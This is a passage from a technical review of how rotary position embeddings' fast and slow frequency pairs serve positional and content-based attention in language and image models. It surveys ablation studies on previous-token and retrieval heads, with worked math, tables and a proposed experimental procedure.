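Half a pair is an awkward thing to leave behind. Suppose the experimenter zeroes it after rotation, with the query at position $i$ and the key at position $j$, and write $\alpha$ and $\beta$ for the original directions of their arrows. The surviving product is

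$$A\cos(\alpha + i\omega)\cos(\beta + j\omega) = \tfrac{A}{2}\big[\cos(\varphi + \omega r) + \cos(\alpha+\beta+(i+j)\omega)\big].$$

The ablation leaves half of the original term and adds a new one that depends on $i + j$. Shifting both tokens by the same amount therefore changes the score, which RoPE was designed to prevent.

Chiang and Yogatama mention that implementations reorder the dimensions, but for their account they assume that the dimensions run from fastest to slowest. Bayram explicitly sorts the dimensions by frequency and lists this as an addition to Chiang and Yogatama's method. If Chiang and Yogatama's masks followed storage order, the "last 16" would still all come from the slowest quarter of pairs. The direction of their result would therefore probably hold, but the number of pairs affected would be wrong.

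Papers also use different cutoffs between frequency bands, so the same pair can be classified differently. Pair 40 of Llama 3 8B makes a full turn in about 23,000 tokens. Cheng and colleagues divide the 64 pairs into thirds, which makes it a medium-frequency pair. *Scaling Laws of RoPE-based Extrapolation* (2023) classifies pairs by whether they complete a turn within the training length, here 8,192 tokens, which makes it low-frequency. Wu, Du and Peng use a boundary that moves with the context, so more pairs count as high-frequency as the text gets longer. *How Data Shapes RoPE Frequency Usage* reports that the frequencies a model uses also depend on its training data, so a cutoff by index may not carry over even between models with the same base. Reporting wavelengths in tokens, alongside the distances in the test, avoids most of this confusion.

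### Damage that has little to do with frequency

Removing any band that helps the right key also makes attention less sharp. Suppose the needle's logit is 10 higher than that of each of 4,000 distractors, which gives it 85% of the weight. Removing a band that contributed 2 to that lead, whatever the band's speed, lowers the needle's weight to 43%. To check for this effect, one can multiply the ablated head's logits by a constant until its attention is, on average, as concentrated as before. If recall recovers, the remaining pairs were still enough to distinguish the needle, and the ablation had mostly made attention less sharp.

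A perturbed model also has to process inputs that did not occur in training, and freezing fast pairs is particularly likely to produce them. Suppose that, without rotation, a fast pair adds 3 to the attention score between the query and a common word. With rotation, this contribution averages out to roughly zero across distances, so training put little pressure on the model to avoid it. Freezing the pair adds the full 3 at every distance, which multiplies the word's attention weight by about 20 wherever it occurs. Retrieval might then fail because of the higher score rather than the loss of positional signal. Zeroing the same pair helps separate these two causes because it removes the positional signal without raising the score.

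### When nothing happens

Accuracy can stay at 100% even when an ablation has a large effect. Bayram zeroed 16 dimensions in one OLMo-2 head at a time, for the 30 strongest retrieval heads, and recall stayed at 100% regardless of which dimensions were zeroed. The model favored the correct answer by too large a margin for any single head to change it. The log-probability of the correct answer, or the attention on the needle, can fall well before accuracy does.

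Ablating a single pair can be just as misleading. *Mind the Band* (2026), which studies image-rendering models with a variant of RoPE, reports that zeroing any one of the six fastest frequencies after training barely changed the error. Yet those frequencies carried about a third of a training signal related to depth, and blocking that signal during training recovered much of the quality that models lost when their frequency range was too wide. The frequencies therefore mattered a good deal for how the model learned, which a test on the finished model would have missed.

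Ablating too few heads gives the same false reassurance. In Mistral 7B, zeroing slow dimensions in 30 of the 97 retrieval heads Bayram detected lowered recall by half a percentage point, but zeroing them in all 97 lowered it by 69 points. Ablating the same number of heads in every model therefore makes models with many retrieval heads look robust.

The results also depend on how retrieval heads are identified. Bayram's usual method picks heads whose strongest attention, just before the answer, falls on the needle. A stricter method measures attention back to the needle while the model processes the correct answer token by token. For Qwen2.5 7B, the two methods chose mostly different heads. In Mistral, zeroing slow dimensions in control heads, which were supposed to be unrelated to retrieval, cut recall to 58.5% under the usual method but left it at 100% under the stricter one. The usual method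 had therefore probably left real retrieval heads in the control group.

### Controls

Chiang and Yogatama compared fast dimensions with slow ones, but had no random dimensions or unrelated heads for comparison. Bayram added both, taking the unrelated heads from the same layers as the retrieval heads. Matching layers matters because damage to an early layer affects everything after it.

The random control is less demanding than it looks. Barbero and colleagues found the longest vectors in the slow pairs, so a random set usually removes less from the logit than a slow set of equal size. If an experimenter draws 16 of 128 dimensions one at a time, the set will contain only about one complete pair on average, and the other 14 or so dimensions will each be half of a pair. Drawing whole pairs avoids this. Bayram also zeroed the dimensions with the largest query weights, which is a step towards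 matching by size, but large weights don't guarantee large differences between keys. A better control would remove pairs of another speed whose contributions to the logit vary as much from key to key as those of the band under test.

Shi and colleagues instead compare the band they care about with nine others of equal width. In one small model, they freeze the ten two-pair bands in turn, from the fastest to the slowest.

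Another option is to shuffle the rotation speeds. Li found that rotation-based features accounted for 61% of a link between head weights and previous-token attention in Pythia-410m, and 38% in Pythia-1.4B. After Li scrambled which dimensions were paired and how fast each pair rotated, the features still accounted for 31–38% on average. In the larger model, then, the actual frequencies explained little beyond what could be explained by which dimensions were rotated at all.

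### A procedure

The procedure below edits logits instead of stored keys because, in many current models, several heads share the same keys. Changing a key for one head would also change it for the others that share it.

```
targets = retrieval heads (or previous-token heads),
          found with two detectors on separate prompts
others  = equally many unrelated heads from the same layers
bands   = slow pairs, fast pairs, random whole pairs,
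          pairs matched for how much their terms vary across keys

list each pair's wavelength and its turn over the tested distances
pick a task on which the intact model is good but not perfect

for group in (targets, others):
  for share in (25%, 50%, 100%) of the group:
    for band in bands:
      for width in (2, 4, 8, 16) pairs:
        for action in (zero, freeze):
          run the same prompts, and in each chosen head set
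            old   = rotated dot product of the band / sqrt(d)
            new   = 0 if action is zero,
                    else unrotated dot product / sqrt(d)
            logit = logit - old + new
          record accuracy, log-probability of the answer,
                 attention on the target, spread of attention,
                 perplexity on ordinary text

repeat any damaging run with the spread of attention restored

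call a slow band semantic only if
  zeroing it in the targets hurts more than every control, and
  freezing it does not, though its pairs turn far enough to matter
```

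## Do fast pairs produce local positional attention?

A head that attends to the previous token needs a score that peaks one token back, whatever the tokens are. Barbero and colleagues get one from the construction described earlier, in which attention peaks at a chosen distance, by setting that distance to one. All tokens share one query and one key, turned a single step apart, and for a key $r$ tokens back the term of each pair is

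$$A\cos(\omega(r-1)),$$

which is largest at $r = 1$.

### Why the head needs rotation

Barbero and colleagues ask whether a head can put a share of its attention arbitrarily close to 100% on the previous token in every text up to some fixed length. A head without positional encoding (NoPE) fails when the text is an opening marker followed by the same word twice. The two copies of the word have identical keys, so the third token gives both the same weight. The marker also gets some weight, so the previous token gets less than half. The same example rules out a NoPE head that always attends to the current token.

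The argument holds only in the first layer, since keys in later layers can carry positional information. It still matters for real models, because Gemma 7B has a previous-token head in its first layer.

With RoPE, the weight on the previous token is

$$\frac{1}{1+\sum_{r\neq 1} e^{-A\,(1-\cos(\omega(r-1)))}},$$

where the sum runs over all the other distances in the text. At RoPE's frequencies, no whole number of steps adds up to an exact number of full turns. Every exponent is therefore negative, and the weight approaches 1 as $A$ grows.

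This proof doesn't require a fast pair, but a slower pair needs longer arrows. The previous token's logit exceeds those of its two neighbours by $A(1-\cos\omega)$. For a gap of 10, a pair that turns one radian per token needs an $A$ of about 22, while a pair that turns 0.01 radians needs about 200,000. In Gemma 7B's previous-token head, the lengths of the full query and key vectors cap the logit at about 55 to 102 for the ordinary tokens that Barbero and colleagues measured, so the slower pair can't separate neighbouring tokens by that much.

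A fast pair has the opposite weakness, because its score repeatedly returns to near its maximum as $r$ grows. At one radian per token, the term is 0.96 of its maximum at $r = 7$. At $r = 711$ it is within two billionths of the maximum, because 710 radians is almost exactly 113 full turns. A head with only this pair could satisfy the theorem only if its arrows were unrealistically long. Adding slower pairs solves the problem. The table shows the summed score when each pair has $A = 1$.

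| Tokens back | ω = 1 | ω = 1 and 0.5 | ω = 1, 0.5 and 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.54 | 1.42 | 2.39 |
| **1** | **1.00** | **2.00** | **3.00** |
| 2 | 0.54 | 1.42 | 2.39 |
| 7 | 0.96 | −0.03 | 0.04 |
| 14 | 0.91 | 1.88 | 0.89 |
| 26 | 0.99 | 1.99 | 2.99 |

The second pair cancels the false peak at 7 tokens but leaves one at 14. The third cancels that one and leaves another at 26. Each added pair contributes less to the lead over the neighbours (0.46, then 0.12, then 0.03) and more to ruling out distant tokens. A good previous-token head should therefore depend most on the fastest pairs and somewhat on slightly slower ones.

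### Positional heads in Gemma 7B

The two first-layer heads that stood out for their use of fast pairs fit this account. Head 5 attends to the current token and head 8 to the previous one. A head in the last layer also attends to the current token, and most of its length is in the fastest pairs. Barbero and colleagues do not know what purpose attending to the current token serves, and suggest it may be an accident of training.

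To see how closely these heads follow the construction, they compared each logit with the upper limit set by the lengths of its query and key. A logit reaches this limit only if the query and key are perfectly aligned after rotation. The current-token heads reach roughly 70–80% of the limit in the first layer and 80–90% in the last, while the previous-token head reaches only 18–45%.

Barbero and colleagues expected a larger gap there because this head has to learn a different rotation for each pair. But the limit also includes the slow pairs, which could point in any direction without disturbing the pattern because they add nearly the same amount to each key's logit. Comparing each pair separately would show whether the fast pairs are as well aligned as the construction requires. Either way, the head attends far more to the previous token than to the current one. In the seven cases listed,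 the previous token's logit is 11 to 30 higher, which gives it at least about 40,000 times the weight.

The construction also requires keys that hardly differ between tokens, and Cheng and colleagues tested this in Gemma 7B, Llama 3 8B Instruct and Qwen2.5 7B Instruct. They used 500 long prompts, cut to 6,000 tokens, to look for heads that put an average of at least 10% of their attention at one fixed distance. One of these is head 7 in layer 0 of Gemma 7B, which is probably the head that Barbero and colleagues call head 8, since Cheng and colleagues count from zero. A single direction accounts for 94% of the total squared length of the head's keys, and another direction accounts for 89% of the total for its queries.

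In the first layer, this uniformity has two sources. In Gemma 7B and Llama 3, the token vectors share a large common component, which the head's weights extract. Qwen2.5 instead adds a fixed vector to every key. In the heads where this vector is largest, its length is about 467, compared with about 7 for the part of the key that depends on the token.

If the keys are almost identical, the heads should still attend by position when the text is nonsense. Cheng and colleagues repeated the measurement on tokens drawn at random from the vocabulary, and the pattern held. Gemma's first-layer head put 99.9% of its attention on the previous token, up from 90% on real text. Among the three strongest previous-token heads in each of the three models, eight of the nine attended to the previous token more on random tokens than on real text. One head in Gemma's layer 19 went from 36% to 74%. So content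 does affect these heads. On real text it draws some of their attention elsewhere, and the positional pattern remains when there is nothing to match.

### Freezing the fast pairs

Cheng and colleagues ran the most direct test, which is to stop the fast pairs from rotating in heads already known to attend to the previous token. They divided 64 pairs into a fast, a medium and a slow third, froze six evenly spaced pairs from one third at a time, and recomputed each head's attention. The table gives the average share of attention on the previous token for the three strongest heads in each model.

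| Model and head | Intact | Six fast pairs frozen | Six medium pairs frozen | Six slow pairs frozen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 7B, layer 0, head 7 | 0.904 | 0.043 | 0.902 | 0.902 |
| Gemma 7B, layer 19, head 13 | 0.364 | 0.282 | 0.282 | 0.282 |
| Gemma 7B, layer 13, head 3 | 0.333 | 0.274 | 0.274 | 0.274 |
| Llama 3 8B, layer 0, head 2 | 0.560 | 0.114 | 0.530 | 0.557 |
| Llama 3 8B, layer 14, head 26 | 0.516 | 0.077 | 0.509 | 0.515 |
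| Llama 3 8B, layer 1, head 20 | 0.333 | 0.035 | 0.331 | 0.341 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, layer 21, head 15 | 0.699 | 0.114 | 0.653 | 0.693 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, layer 13, head 13 | 0.664 | 0.108 | 0.629 | 0.654 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, layer 0, head 6 | 0.655 | 0.120 | 0.558 | 0.647 |

In Llama 3 and Qwen2.5, freezing six fast pairs removes 80–90% of the attention to the previous token in each of these heads. Freezing medium pairs removes at most 15%, and freezing slow pairs at most about 2%.

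Part of this result was inevitable because the medium third in Llama 3 starts at a wavelength of about 470 tokens, too long for its pairs to usefully separate adjacent tokens. The collapse in the later layers is more informative. A head in layer 14 could have found the previous token using positional information from earlier layers, and freezing its fast pairs would then have had little effect. The head evidently relies on its own rotation instead.

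Two of the three Gemma heads don't fit this pattern, because their attention falls by the same amount, to three decimal places, whichever pairs are frozen. An identical drop from three different interventions looks more like a mismatch between the original and recomputed attention than an effect of any frequency. It is also somewhat unclear which Gemma pairs were in each group, because the paper describes the split for 64 pairs and Gemma 7B has 128. If freezing any of the three bands really has no effect on these two heads, they may be using positional marks, or the fast pairs that Cheng and colleagues left rotating may be enough to sustain their attention.

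Heads that attend to the *current* token are harder to disrupt. With six fast pairs frozen, the three strongest in each model keep between 57% and 97% of their original attention to it. In Gemma's first-layer example, this attention falls only from 1.000 to 0.884. This is probably because the current token's logit starts so high that it can drop a lot and still be the highest. In the logits that Barbero and colleagues list for what is probably the same head, it is 35 to 300 above the previous token's.

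Fast pairs also affect attention at long distances. Cheng and colleagues list 24 heads from Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 that have faint peaks at fixed distances of 500 to 5,000 tokens, each with a fraction of a percent of the head's attention. Freezing fast pairs weakens the peak in every one of these heads, while freezing medium pairs often strengthens it. Many of the peaks may be side effects of local attention, like the false peaks at 14 and 26 tokens in the worked example, because 19 of the 24 heads also appear in the paper's lists of previous-token heads. Nothing suggests that the models use such side effects, though the results could also mean that fast pairs serve long-range positional attention.

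Cheng and colleagues also prove that gradient descent on a simplified two-layer model produces a previous-token head. They assume that the cosines of the faster pairs sum to nearly a single spike, and that only slow pairs carry the content that varies between tokens. The proof shows that these conditions are sufficient, but it is not evidence for the division between fast and slow pairs, because they assume it.

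### Does the model need the pattern?

Li's deletion of the sine part, described earlier, harmed the model's predictions, although an attention pattern can collapse without harming them. Li tested this on repeated sequences of random tokens, which a model can predict only by finding the earlier copy. Li changed one head at a time, so the other heads in each model served as controls.

Changing the strongest previous-token head did the most damage in both Pythia-410m and Pythia-1.4B. In Llama 3 8B, the most damaging change was to the second strongest of 1,024 heads. The loss rose from 0.56 to 1.11 in Pythia-1.4B and from 0.30 to 0.91 in Llama 3. In Pythia-410m it rose about fourfold, so the typical probability of the correct next token fell from about 59% to 11%. Li's plot of the critical Pythia-410m head's average score by distance shows that the peak at one token flattened. For 92% to 99%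 of heads, depending on the model, changing the head shifted the loss by less than 0.01.

Most other strong previous-token heads had almost no effect when changed alone, probably because several heads can supply the same information. The result therefore shows that some previous-token heads are critical but gives little evidence about the rest.

Li changed all of a head's rotary pairs together, but we can still narrow down which speeds were responsible in the Pythia-410m head. That model rotates only a quarter of each head's 64 dimensions, or eight pairs. At a distance of one token, the sine part of the four slowest pairs is at most 1% of their amplitude. Unless those pairs have far larger amplitudes than the others, nearly all of what the deletion removed at that distance came from the four fastest pairs. Across the heads of Llama 3 8B, the previous-token score also correlates at 0.68 with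 how concentrated a head's directional rotation is in fast pairs.

The evidence is better for Llama 3 because its critical head, head 26 in layer 14, is also in the table above. Freezing six fast pairs cuts this head's attention to the previous token by 85%, and deleting the head's sine part triples the model's loss on repeated sequences. Together, these results connect fast rotation to the attention pattern and the pattern to the model's output. The link is imperfect because Li used the base model, Cheng and colleagues used the instruction-tuned version, and the two interventions differ. Freezing or zeroing only the fast pairs of such a head and measuring the loss would settle the question, but this experiment still appears to be missing.

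In Pythia, the head that later became critical increased its attention to the previous token from 0.37 to 0.95 between training steps 512 and 1,000, while the directional share of its rotation rose from among the lowest in the model to the top tenth. Li had planned to test whether the directional share could identify the head in advance, but it could not. The rotation and the behaviour seem to develop together during training.

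These results don't make fast rotation indispensable. Li's small models developed a substitute when training blocked the sine part. Barbero and colleagues trained models without rotating the fastest quarter of pairs, and these models predicted text about as well as ordinary ones.

The induction head that receives the previous-token information should depend much less on rotation, because it matches content. Bento (2026), in *A Geometric Invariant of Attention Predicts Head Specialization from Weights Alone*, tested this with a predictor computed without running any text through the heads. The predictor compares how much rotation changes a head's table of possible scores with the size of the unrotated table, averaged over distances of 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on. A head with most of its weight in slow pairs gets a low value.

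In four models with 135 million to 7 billion parameters, this value correlated with induction behaviour at −0.55 to −0.74. The ten strongest induction heads in each model all had values in the lowest 7–30%. This is consistent with *Does RoPE Prevent or Degrade Retrieval Heads?*, which found that recall survives when fast dimensions in retrieval heads are zeroed. But it is only a correlation, and many heads with low values do no induction.

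### The apostrophe head

Gemma 7B's apostrophe head attends to the previous token only if that token is an apostrophe, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that fast pairs are purely positional.

Barbero and colleagues report logits of about 7 for an apostrophe one token back, about 2 for the opening marker, and between roughly 0 and −12 for all other tokens. In a text of 17 tokens, the apostrophe would therefore get at least 98% of the attention. Position matters as well as content. Their text contains apostrophes in three places, and an apostrophe that gets a logit of about 7 from the next token gets no more than about 0 from later ones.

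The fastest pairs are visibly active in this head, and they could respond to content and position together. If apostrophes have long vectors in the fast pairs and other tokens have short ones, the pairs give a high score only to an apostrophe at the right distance. Under the shuffling test of Urrutia and colleagues, such a pair would count as neither positional nor symbolic.

Nobody has ablated the fast pairs of this head, so the only evidence for their role is the lengths of the arrows and the fit with the pattern. If the account is right, fast pairs are less limited than the hypothesis suggests, because they can carry content as long as it is needed at a fixed short distance.

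### Fast pairs in image models

Another test comes from image generation, where the effect of position is visible in the output. *Untwisting RoPE* (Mikaeili, Patashnik and colleagues, 2026) studied Flux, a diffusion transformer. This kind of model turns noise into an image step by step, while patches of the image attend to one another and to the text prompt. Some rotary pairs encode a patch's horizontal position and others its vertical position, and each group ranges from fast to slow.

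They first zeroed either the fast or the slow components and averaged the attention over several layers and four stages of the process. With the slow components zeroed, a patch attended mainly to patches at or near its own position. With the fast components zeroed, it attended to similar parts of the image regardless of their position.

A common way to give a new image the style of a reference image is to let patches of the new image attend to patches of the reference. Both images use the same coordinates, so each new patch is at distance zero from the reference patch in the same place, and the fast pairs increase attention to that patch most. As a result, the model can copy the reference's content as well as its style. When asked for a wooden statue of a giraffe in the style of a wooden bull, Flux produced the bull again.

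Mikaeili and colleagues multiplied the reference image's keys by a factor that rises smoothly from below 1 for the fastest pair to above 1 for the slowest:

$$s_n = s_{\text{fast}} + (s_{\text{slow}} - s_{\text{fast}})\left(\frac{n}{N-1}\right)^2,$$

where $n$ is the pair's index, counted from 0, and $N$ is the number of pairs for that direction. Queries, text keys and the new image's own keys stayed as they were. Attention then moved from the aligned patch to one with similar content, for example from one cat's ear to the other cat's ear, and the model took over the style without the subject.

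The full method weakens fast pairs and strengthens slow ones, so its success alone doesn't show which change matters. In the attention maps, weakening the fast pairs was enough to move attention towards similar content. Strengthening the slow pairs had a similar effect, which makes sense if the two bands compete. As a control, weakening only the slow pairs left the copying in place, so a general reduction in attention to the reference doesn't explain the improvement.

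Turning off rotation entirely for the reference badly distorted the images. Mikaeili and colleagues conclude that the model still needs positional structure in the reference. Another possible cause is that frozen fast pairs can produce attention scores unlike those in training, which damping avoids.

A rival method shifts the reference image's coordinates sideways so that no patch is aligned with its counterpart. This reduces copying, but when attention to the reference is increased, copied fragments return at regular intervals across the image. Damping the fast pairs removes these fragments. One would expect this repetition from fast pairs because their score returns to its peak after every full turn.

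The evidence comes mostly from inspecting attention maps and images, and the paper doesn't measure how much attention moved. In its user study, 25 people ranked the outputs of five methods, and this one came first with an average of 2.40 points out of 3, against 1.26 for the runner-up. That supports the method as a tool for style transfer more than it supports the explanation. Damping the fast pairs also removes any content they carried, along with their positional signal. An image patch can attend in every direction, including to its own position in another image, so the result is stronger evidence about fast pairs in general than about how a language model finds the previous word.

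## What happens to long-range retrieval when slow pairs are zeroed?

If slow pairs match content over long distances, zeroing them in a model's retrieval heads should make the model miss facts from far back in the text, while zeroing fast pairs in the same heads should not. Chiang and Yogatama were the first to test this. They suspected that fast pairs help little with long-range retrieval, because the sign of a fast pair's term depends on exactly how far away the fact is. A toy attention head they trained barely used its fast dimensions. They then checked whether the same was true of the instruction-tuned versions of Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen2.5 7B and OLMo-2 7B, which all have 128 dimensions per head.

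### Twenty documents and one answer

In their main task, a model gets 20 documents and a question that only one of them answers. The test has 2,655 questions, and the answer is in the first, tenth or twentieth document. To find retrieval heads, they added up the attention from the question and answer back to the instruction and documents, ignoring the opening marker, and kept the heads that scored above 0.5. This criterion is looser than the copying test described earlier, since a head can attend to the documents without copying anything from them. In the chosen heads, they zeroed the first or last 16 or 32 dimensions. The table gives the percentage of correct answers, averaged over the three answer positions.

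| Model | Intact | First 16 zeroed | First 32 zeroed | Last 16 zeroed | Last 32 zeroed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 54.09 | 54.95 | 53.39 | 27.70 | 15.18 |
| OLMo-2 7B | 56.66 | 56.86 | 56.90 | 46.15 | 36.57 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 58.72 | 61.31 | 56.53 | 19.91 | 0.58 |

Zeroing the last 16 dimensions cuts Llama's accuracy by half and Qwen's by two thirds, while all three models do slightly better when the first 16 are zeroed.

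It isn't certain whether Chiang and Yogatama sorted the dimensions by speed before masking them, though this affects the exact cutoff more than the contrast. Their report that the query weights grow with the dimension's index hints that they did, because in storage order the weights should grow, drop at the midpoint and grow again.

The damage also depends on where the answer is. The next table compares the intact model with the same model with its last 16 dimensions zeroed.

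| Model | Answer in first document | In tenth | In twentieth, next to the question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 60.49 → 13.82 | 53.18 → 17.29 | 48.59 → 51.98 |
| OLMo-2 7B | 59.32 → 42.21 | 53.45 → 40.11 | 57.21 → 56.12 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 60.41 → 19.62 | 57.14 → 20.60 | 58.61 → 19.51 |

Llama and OLMo still find the answer when it is close by. One explanation is that more pairs count as slow over a short distance. Pair 32 of Llama 3.1 turns 0.14 radians over 100 tokens, so it can still match content at that distance, but over 3,000 tokens it turns 4.2 radians, which makes its match unreliable. The models could then use many other pairs to retrieve a nearby answer. Qwen doesn't fit this explanation. Its rotary base is twice as large, so it should have at least as many usable pairs at short range, yet it misses the near answer as often as the far one.

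### Short problems suffer too

In their preprint, Chiang and Yogatama concluded that the last dimensions are crucial at long distances and less so at short ones. The published version adds other tasks, including GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems a few sentences long, and the GSM8K results make that conclusion harder to defend. Zeroing the last 16 dimensions in the same heads lowers Llama's score from 59.7 to 0.9, Qwen's from 81.8 to 6.1 and OLMo's from 64.6 to 29.3. So these heads need their slow pairs for something that short texts also require, perhaps finding the right number in the problem or in the model's own working.

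Results on the other added tasks were mostly similar to those on the first. When intact, Llama and Qwen repeated a hidden passkey every time, but without the last 16 dimensions they did so 0% and 16% of the time, respectively. Their scores on finding the passage that a summary describes fell from above 90 to below 5. OLMo-2 7B scored only 20 and 3 on these two tasks when intact, so its scores could not fall much further.

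Zeroing a few dimensions hurts a larger model, OLMo-2 32B, less. Its GSM8K score falls from 83.3 to 74.8 when the last 16 dimensions are zeroed, to 21.8 with 32, and to 1.4 with 64. Zeroing the first 64, half of each head, still leaves it at 81.8. The fast dimensions matter more in Qwen, which loses nine points on GSM8K when its first 32 are zeroed.

### A needle test with controls

These results don't show that speed causes the effect. Removing any 16 dimensions that a head uses heavily might do the same, or removing them from any heads. In *Does RoPE Prevent or Degrade Retrieval Heads?*, Bayram (June 2026) adds the missing comparisons.

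The task is the passphrase test described earlier, set in long excerpts from old books, and only an exact answer counts. By the usual criterion, a retrieval head is one whose strongest attention falls on the needle in more than 10% of prompts. Bayram found 42 retrieval heads in Llama 2 7B, 47 in Llama 3.1 8B, 59 in Qwen2.5 7B and 87 in OLMo-2 7B, or 4–9% of all heads. The counts show no sign that a larger RoPE base prevents retrieval heads from forming, which was one worry behind the study, although the four models also differ in many other ways.

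Before removing any frequencies, Bayram deleted the whole output of the detected retrieval heads. OLMo's recall dropped from 100% to zero, while deleting 87 other randomly chosen heads instead left it at 100%. In Qwen, deleting 58 retrieval heads lowered recall to 58%, while deleting 58 other heads left recall unchanged.

In the main experiment, Bayram sorted the dimensions of OLMo's 30 strongest retrieval heads by frequency, then zeroed 16 per head in all 30 heads at once. The test used 200 prompts of 4,096 tokens with the needle in the middle. Zeroing the 16 slowest dimensions reduced recall to 88.5%. Recall stayed at 100% when Bayram instead zeroed the 16 fastest, 16 random ones, or the 16 with the largest query weights. It also stayed at 100% when the 16 slowest dimensions were zeroed in 30 unrelated heads from the same layers.

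The 11.5-point drop is very unlikely to be due to chance. The slow and fast conditions used the same prompts, and the model failed on 23 of them only when the slow dimensions were missing, and on none only when the fast ones were missing. Two repetitions with other random seeds gave 86% and 91%.

### How far do the missing pairs turn?

Larger doses do far more damage. To see what they remove, it helps to work out how much each pair rotates during the task. OLMo-2 7B has a base of 500,000, so over 4,096 tokens pair $n$ turns by

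$$4096 \times 500{,}000^{-n/64} \text{ radians.}$$

The table lists this angle next to the recall Bayram measured. The angle is for the fastest of the zeroed slow pairs, so the other zeroed pairs turn less.

| Dimensions zeroed per head | Slow pairs affected | Largest turn over 4,096 tokens | Recall without the slowest | Recall without as many random ones |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 60–63 | 0.02 rad (1°) | 98.5% | 100% |
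| 16 | 56–63 | 0.04 rad (2°) | 88.5% | 100% |
| 32 | 48–63 | 0.22 rad (12°) | 17.5% | 98% |
| 48 | 40–63 | 1.1 rad (64°) | 11.5% | 87% |
| 64 | 32–63 | 5.8 rad (332°) | 7% | 37.5% |

The row for 32 dimensions is the most informative, because zeroing the slowest 32 nearly eliminates recall, while zeroing a random 32 barely changes recall even though about eight of them are among the slowest 32. The comparison is less useful at 64 dimensions, because zeroing a random half of a head is already very harmful.

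Exact recall doesn't change until the right answer loses its lead over the alternatives. Zeroing the first eight pairs may have removed most of that lead, so that any further loss would lower recall. The steep fall between 16 and 32 dimensions therefore doesn't show that pairs 48 to 55 matter most.

The needle is in the middle of the text, so these pairs turn only about half as far between the needle and the question as they do over the whole text. For the 16 slowest pairs, that is at most 0.11 radians. If a query and key start out aligned, a turn of 0.11 radians lowers their term in the dot product by 0.6%. Zeroing these pairs therefore removed almost the same dot product that a NoPE head would compute from the same vectors.

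Bayram reads the result differently and describes the slow dimensions as the ones that "encode long-range position". The argument is partly sound, because a head that must match a key thousands of tokens away needs pairs that haven't turned far over that distance. But the head can make that match without measuring the distance, and pairs that turn by only a few degrees measure it poorly. They could still be useful for measuring it if their arrows were long and started about a quarter turn apart. Zeroing can't rule that out because it removes both the positional and the semantic signal. The experiment establishes only that retrieval needs these pairs.

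Zeroing the slow pairs doesn't show whether they are enough for retrieval on their own. *Full Attention Strikes Back* (2026) relies on them being enough. It proposes a more efficient form of attention that selects tokens for retrieval heads using only a small set of slow dimensions, on the grounds that these preserve the retrieval signal.

### Is the damage specific to retrieval?

To check whether the model had become worse at language in general, Bayram measured perplexity on eight plain passages of 4,096 tokens. In OLMo, zeroing 16 slow dimensions raised perplexity from 2.17 to 2.19, or 0.9%, compared with the 11.5% loss in recall. Bayram had decided in advance to call the effect specific to retrieval if the percentage rise in perplexity was less than a third of the percentage loss in recall.

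This is a lenient test because the two percentages measure different things. Perplexity averages over every token, and most tokens in ordinary prose depend on the last few words, so a model could lose all its long-range recall and still predict most of them well. A perplexity of 2.17 is also very low for books, so the passages may have been repetitive or seen in training.

The effect is larger but less specific in Qwen2.5 7B. Zeroing the same 16 dimensions in its 30 strongest heads lowered recall to 31%, averaged over three runs. Perplexity rose by about 10%, and zeroing the slow dimensions of unrelated heads lowered recall to 92%. Bayram therefore calls the effect in Qwen dominated by retrieval rather than specific to it. This fits Chiang and Yogatama's results, in which Qwen lost accuracy on nearby answers and short mathematics problems as well as on distant facts.

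In Qwen, deleting the whole output of 58 retrieval heads left recall at 58%, but removing an eighth of the dimensions from only 30 of those heads left it at 31%. The comparison is loose because the 58% also averages over shorter texts. Still, damaging a head can do more harm than deleting it. A head without its slow pairs may attend to the wrong tokens and add misleading information from them to the token's vector, while a deleted head adds nothing. This interference may account for some of the lost recall.

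Bayram also tested Qwen on text twice as long, at 8,192 tokens. Recall without the slow dimensions was 22%, compared with 28% for the same heads at 4,096 tokens. Bayram concludes that recall depends more on the slow dimensions as context grows. But these are single runs, with only 200 prompts at the shorter length, so a six-point gap could easily be chance. Extra rotation is unlikely to explain the gap, because Qwen's base is 1,000,000 and its eight slowest pairs turn less than 0.05 radians even over the longer text. The longer text also contains more distractors, which would make a weakened match fail more often.

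### Five models and two ways of finding heads

Bayram then zeroed the slowest eighth of the dimensions in half of each model's detected retrieval heads. In the table, "Recall lost" is recall with the fastest dimensions zeroed minus recall with the slowest zeroed, in percentage points. The last column gives recall with the same slow dimensions zeroed in unrelated heads instead.

| Model | Retrieval heads detected | Recall lost | Recall, unrelated heads |
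|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-2 7B | 95 | 12.5 | 100% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 62 | 72 | 89% |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 101 | 58.5 | 100% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 45 | 19.5 | 100% |
| Mistral 7B | 97 | 14 | 0% |

The direction is the same in all five models. The sizes can't be compared, for two reasons.

The loss depends partly on how many heads the experimenter changes. In Qwen2.5 14B, it was 4.5 points with 30% of the detected heads, 58.5 with half and 97.5 with all of them, and Mistral showed a similar rise. In OLMo, however, going from 30 heads to half of the 95 detected added only one point, while doubling the number of zeroed dimensions from 16 to 32 multiplied the loss by seven. OLMo's heads seem to hold the match redundantly across many slow pairs, so zeroing a few pairs leaves enough of it for retrieval.

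The other reason is that "half of the retrieval heads" is not a fixed number. The finished OLMo-2 7B has between 81 and 95 retrieval heads, depending on the run. But when Bayram examined 45 checkpoints from its training, the count was about 100 until roughly two trillion tokens, then rose abruptly to between 300 and 449.

Mistral's zero in the last column is a concern because it means that the supposedly unrelated heads mattered more than the retrieval heads. This problem disappeared with Bayram's stricter detector. Zeroing the slow dimensions in half of the heads it selected removed all of Mistral's recall, and the unrelated heads no longer mattered. Each result comes from a single run, and the stricter detector was tried only on Mistral and Qwen.

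In Qwen, the two detectors share only about a quarter of their heads, yet zeroing slow dimensions in either set lowered the retrieval score by more than 90 points. Bayram takes this as proof that the finding is robust. It also suggests that the two sets probably do successive jobs, because if they were backups for each other, retrieval would have survived damage to one of them. The first detector measures attention when the answer begins, and the stricter one measures it during the whole answer. One set may therefore locate the passphrase while the other copies the remaining characters, and an exact match needs both.

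The asymmetry also appears in the image-rendering models of *Mind the Band*. Zeroing any single slow frequency raised their error by 36% to nearly 1,000%, while zeroing a single fast one barely raised it.

### Very large query and key values

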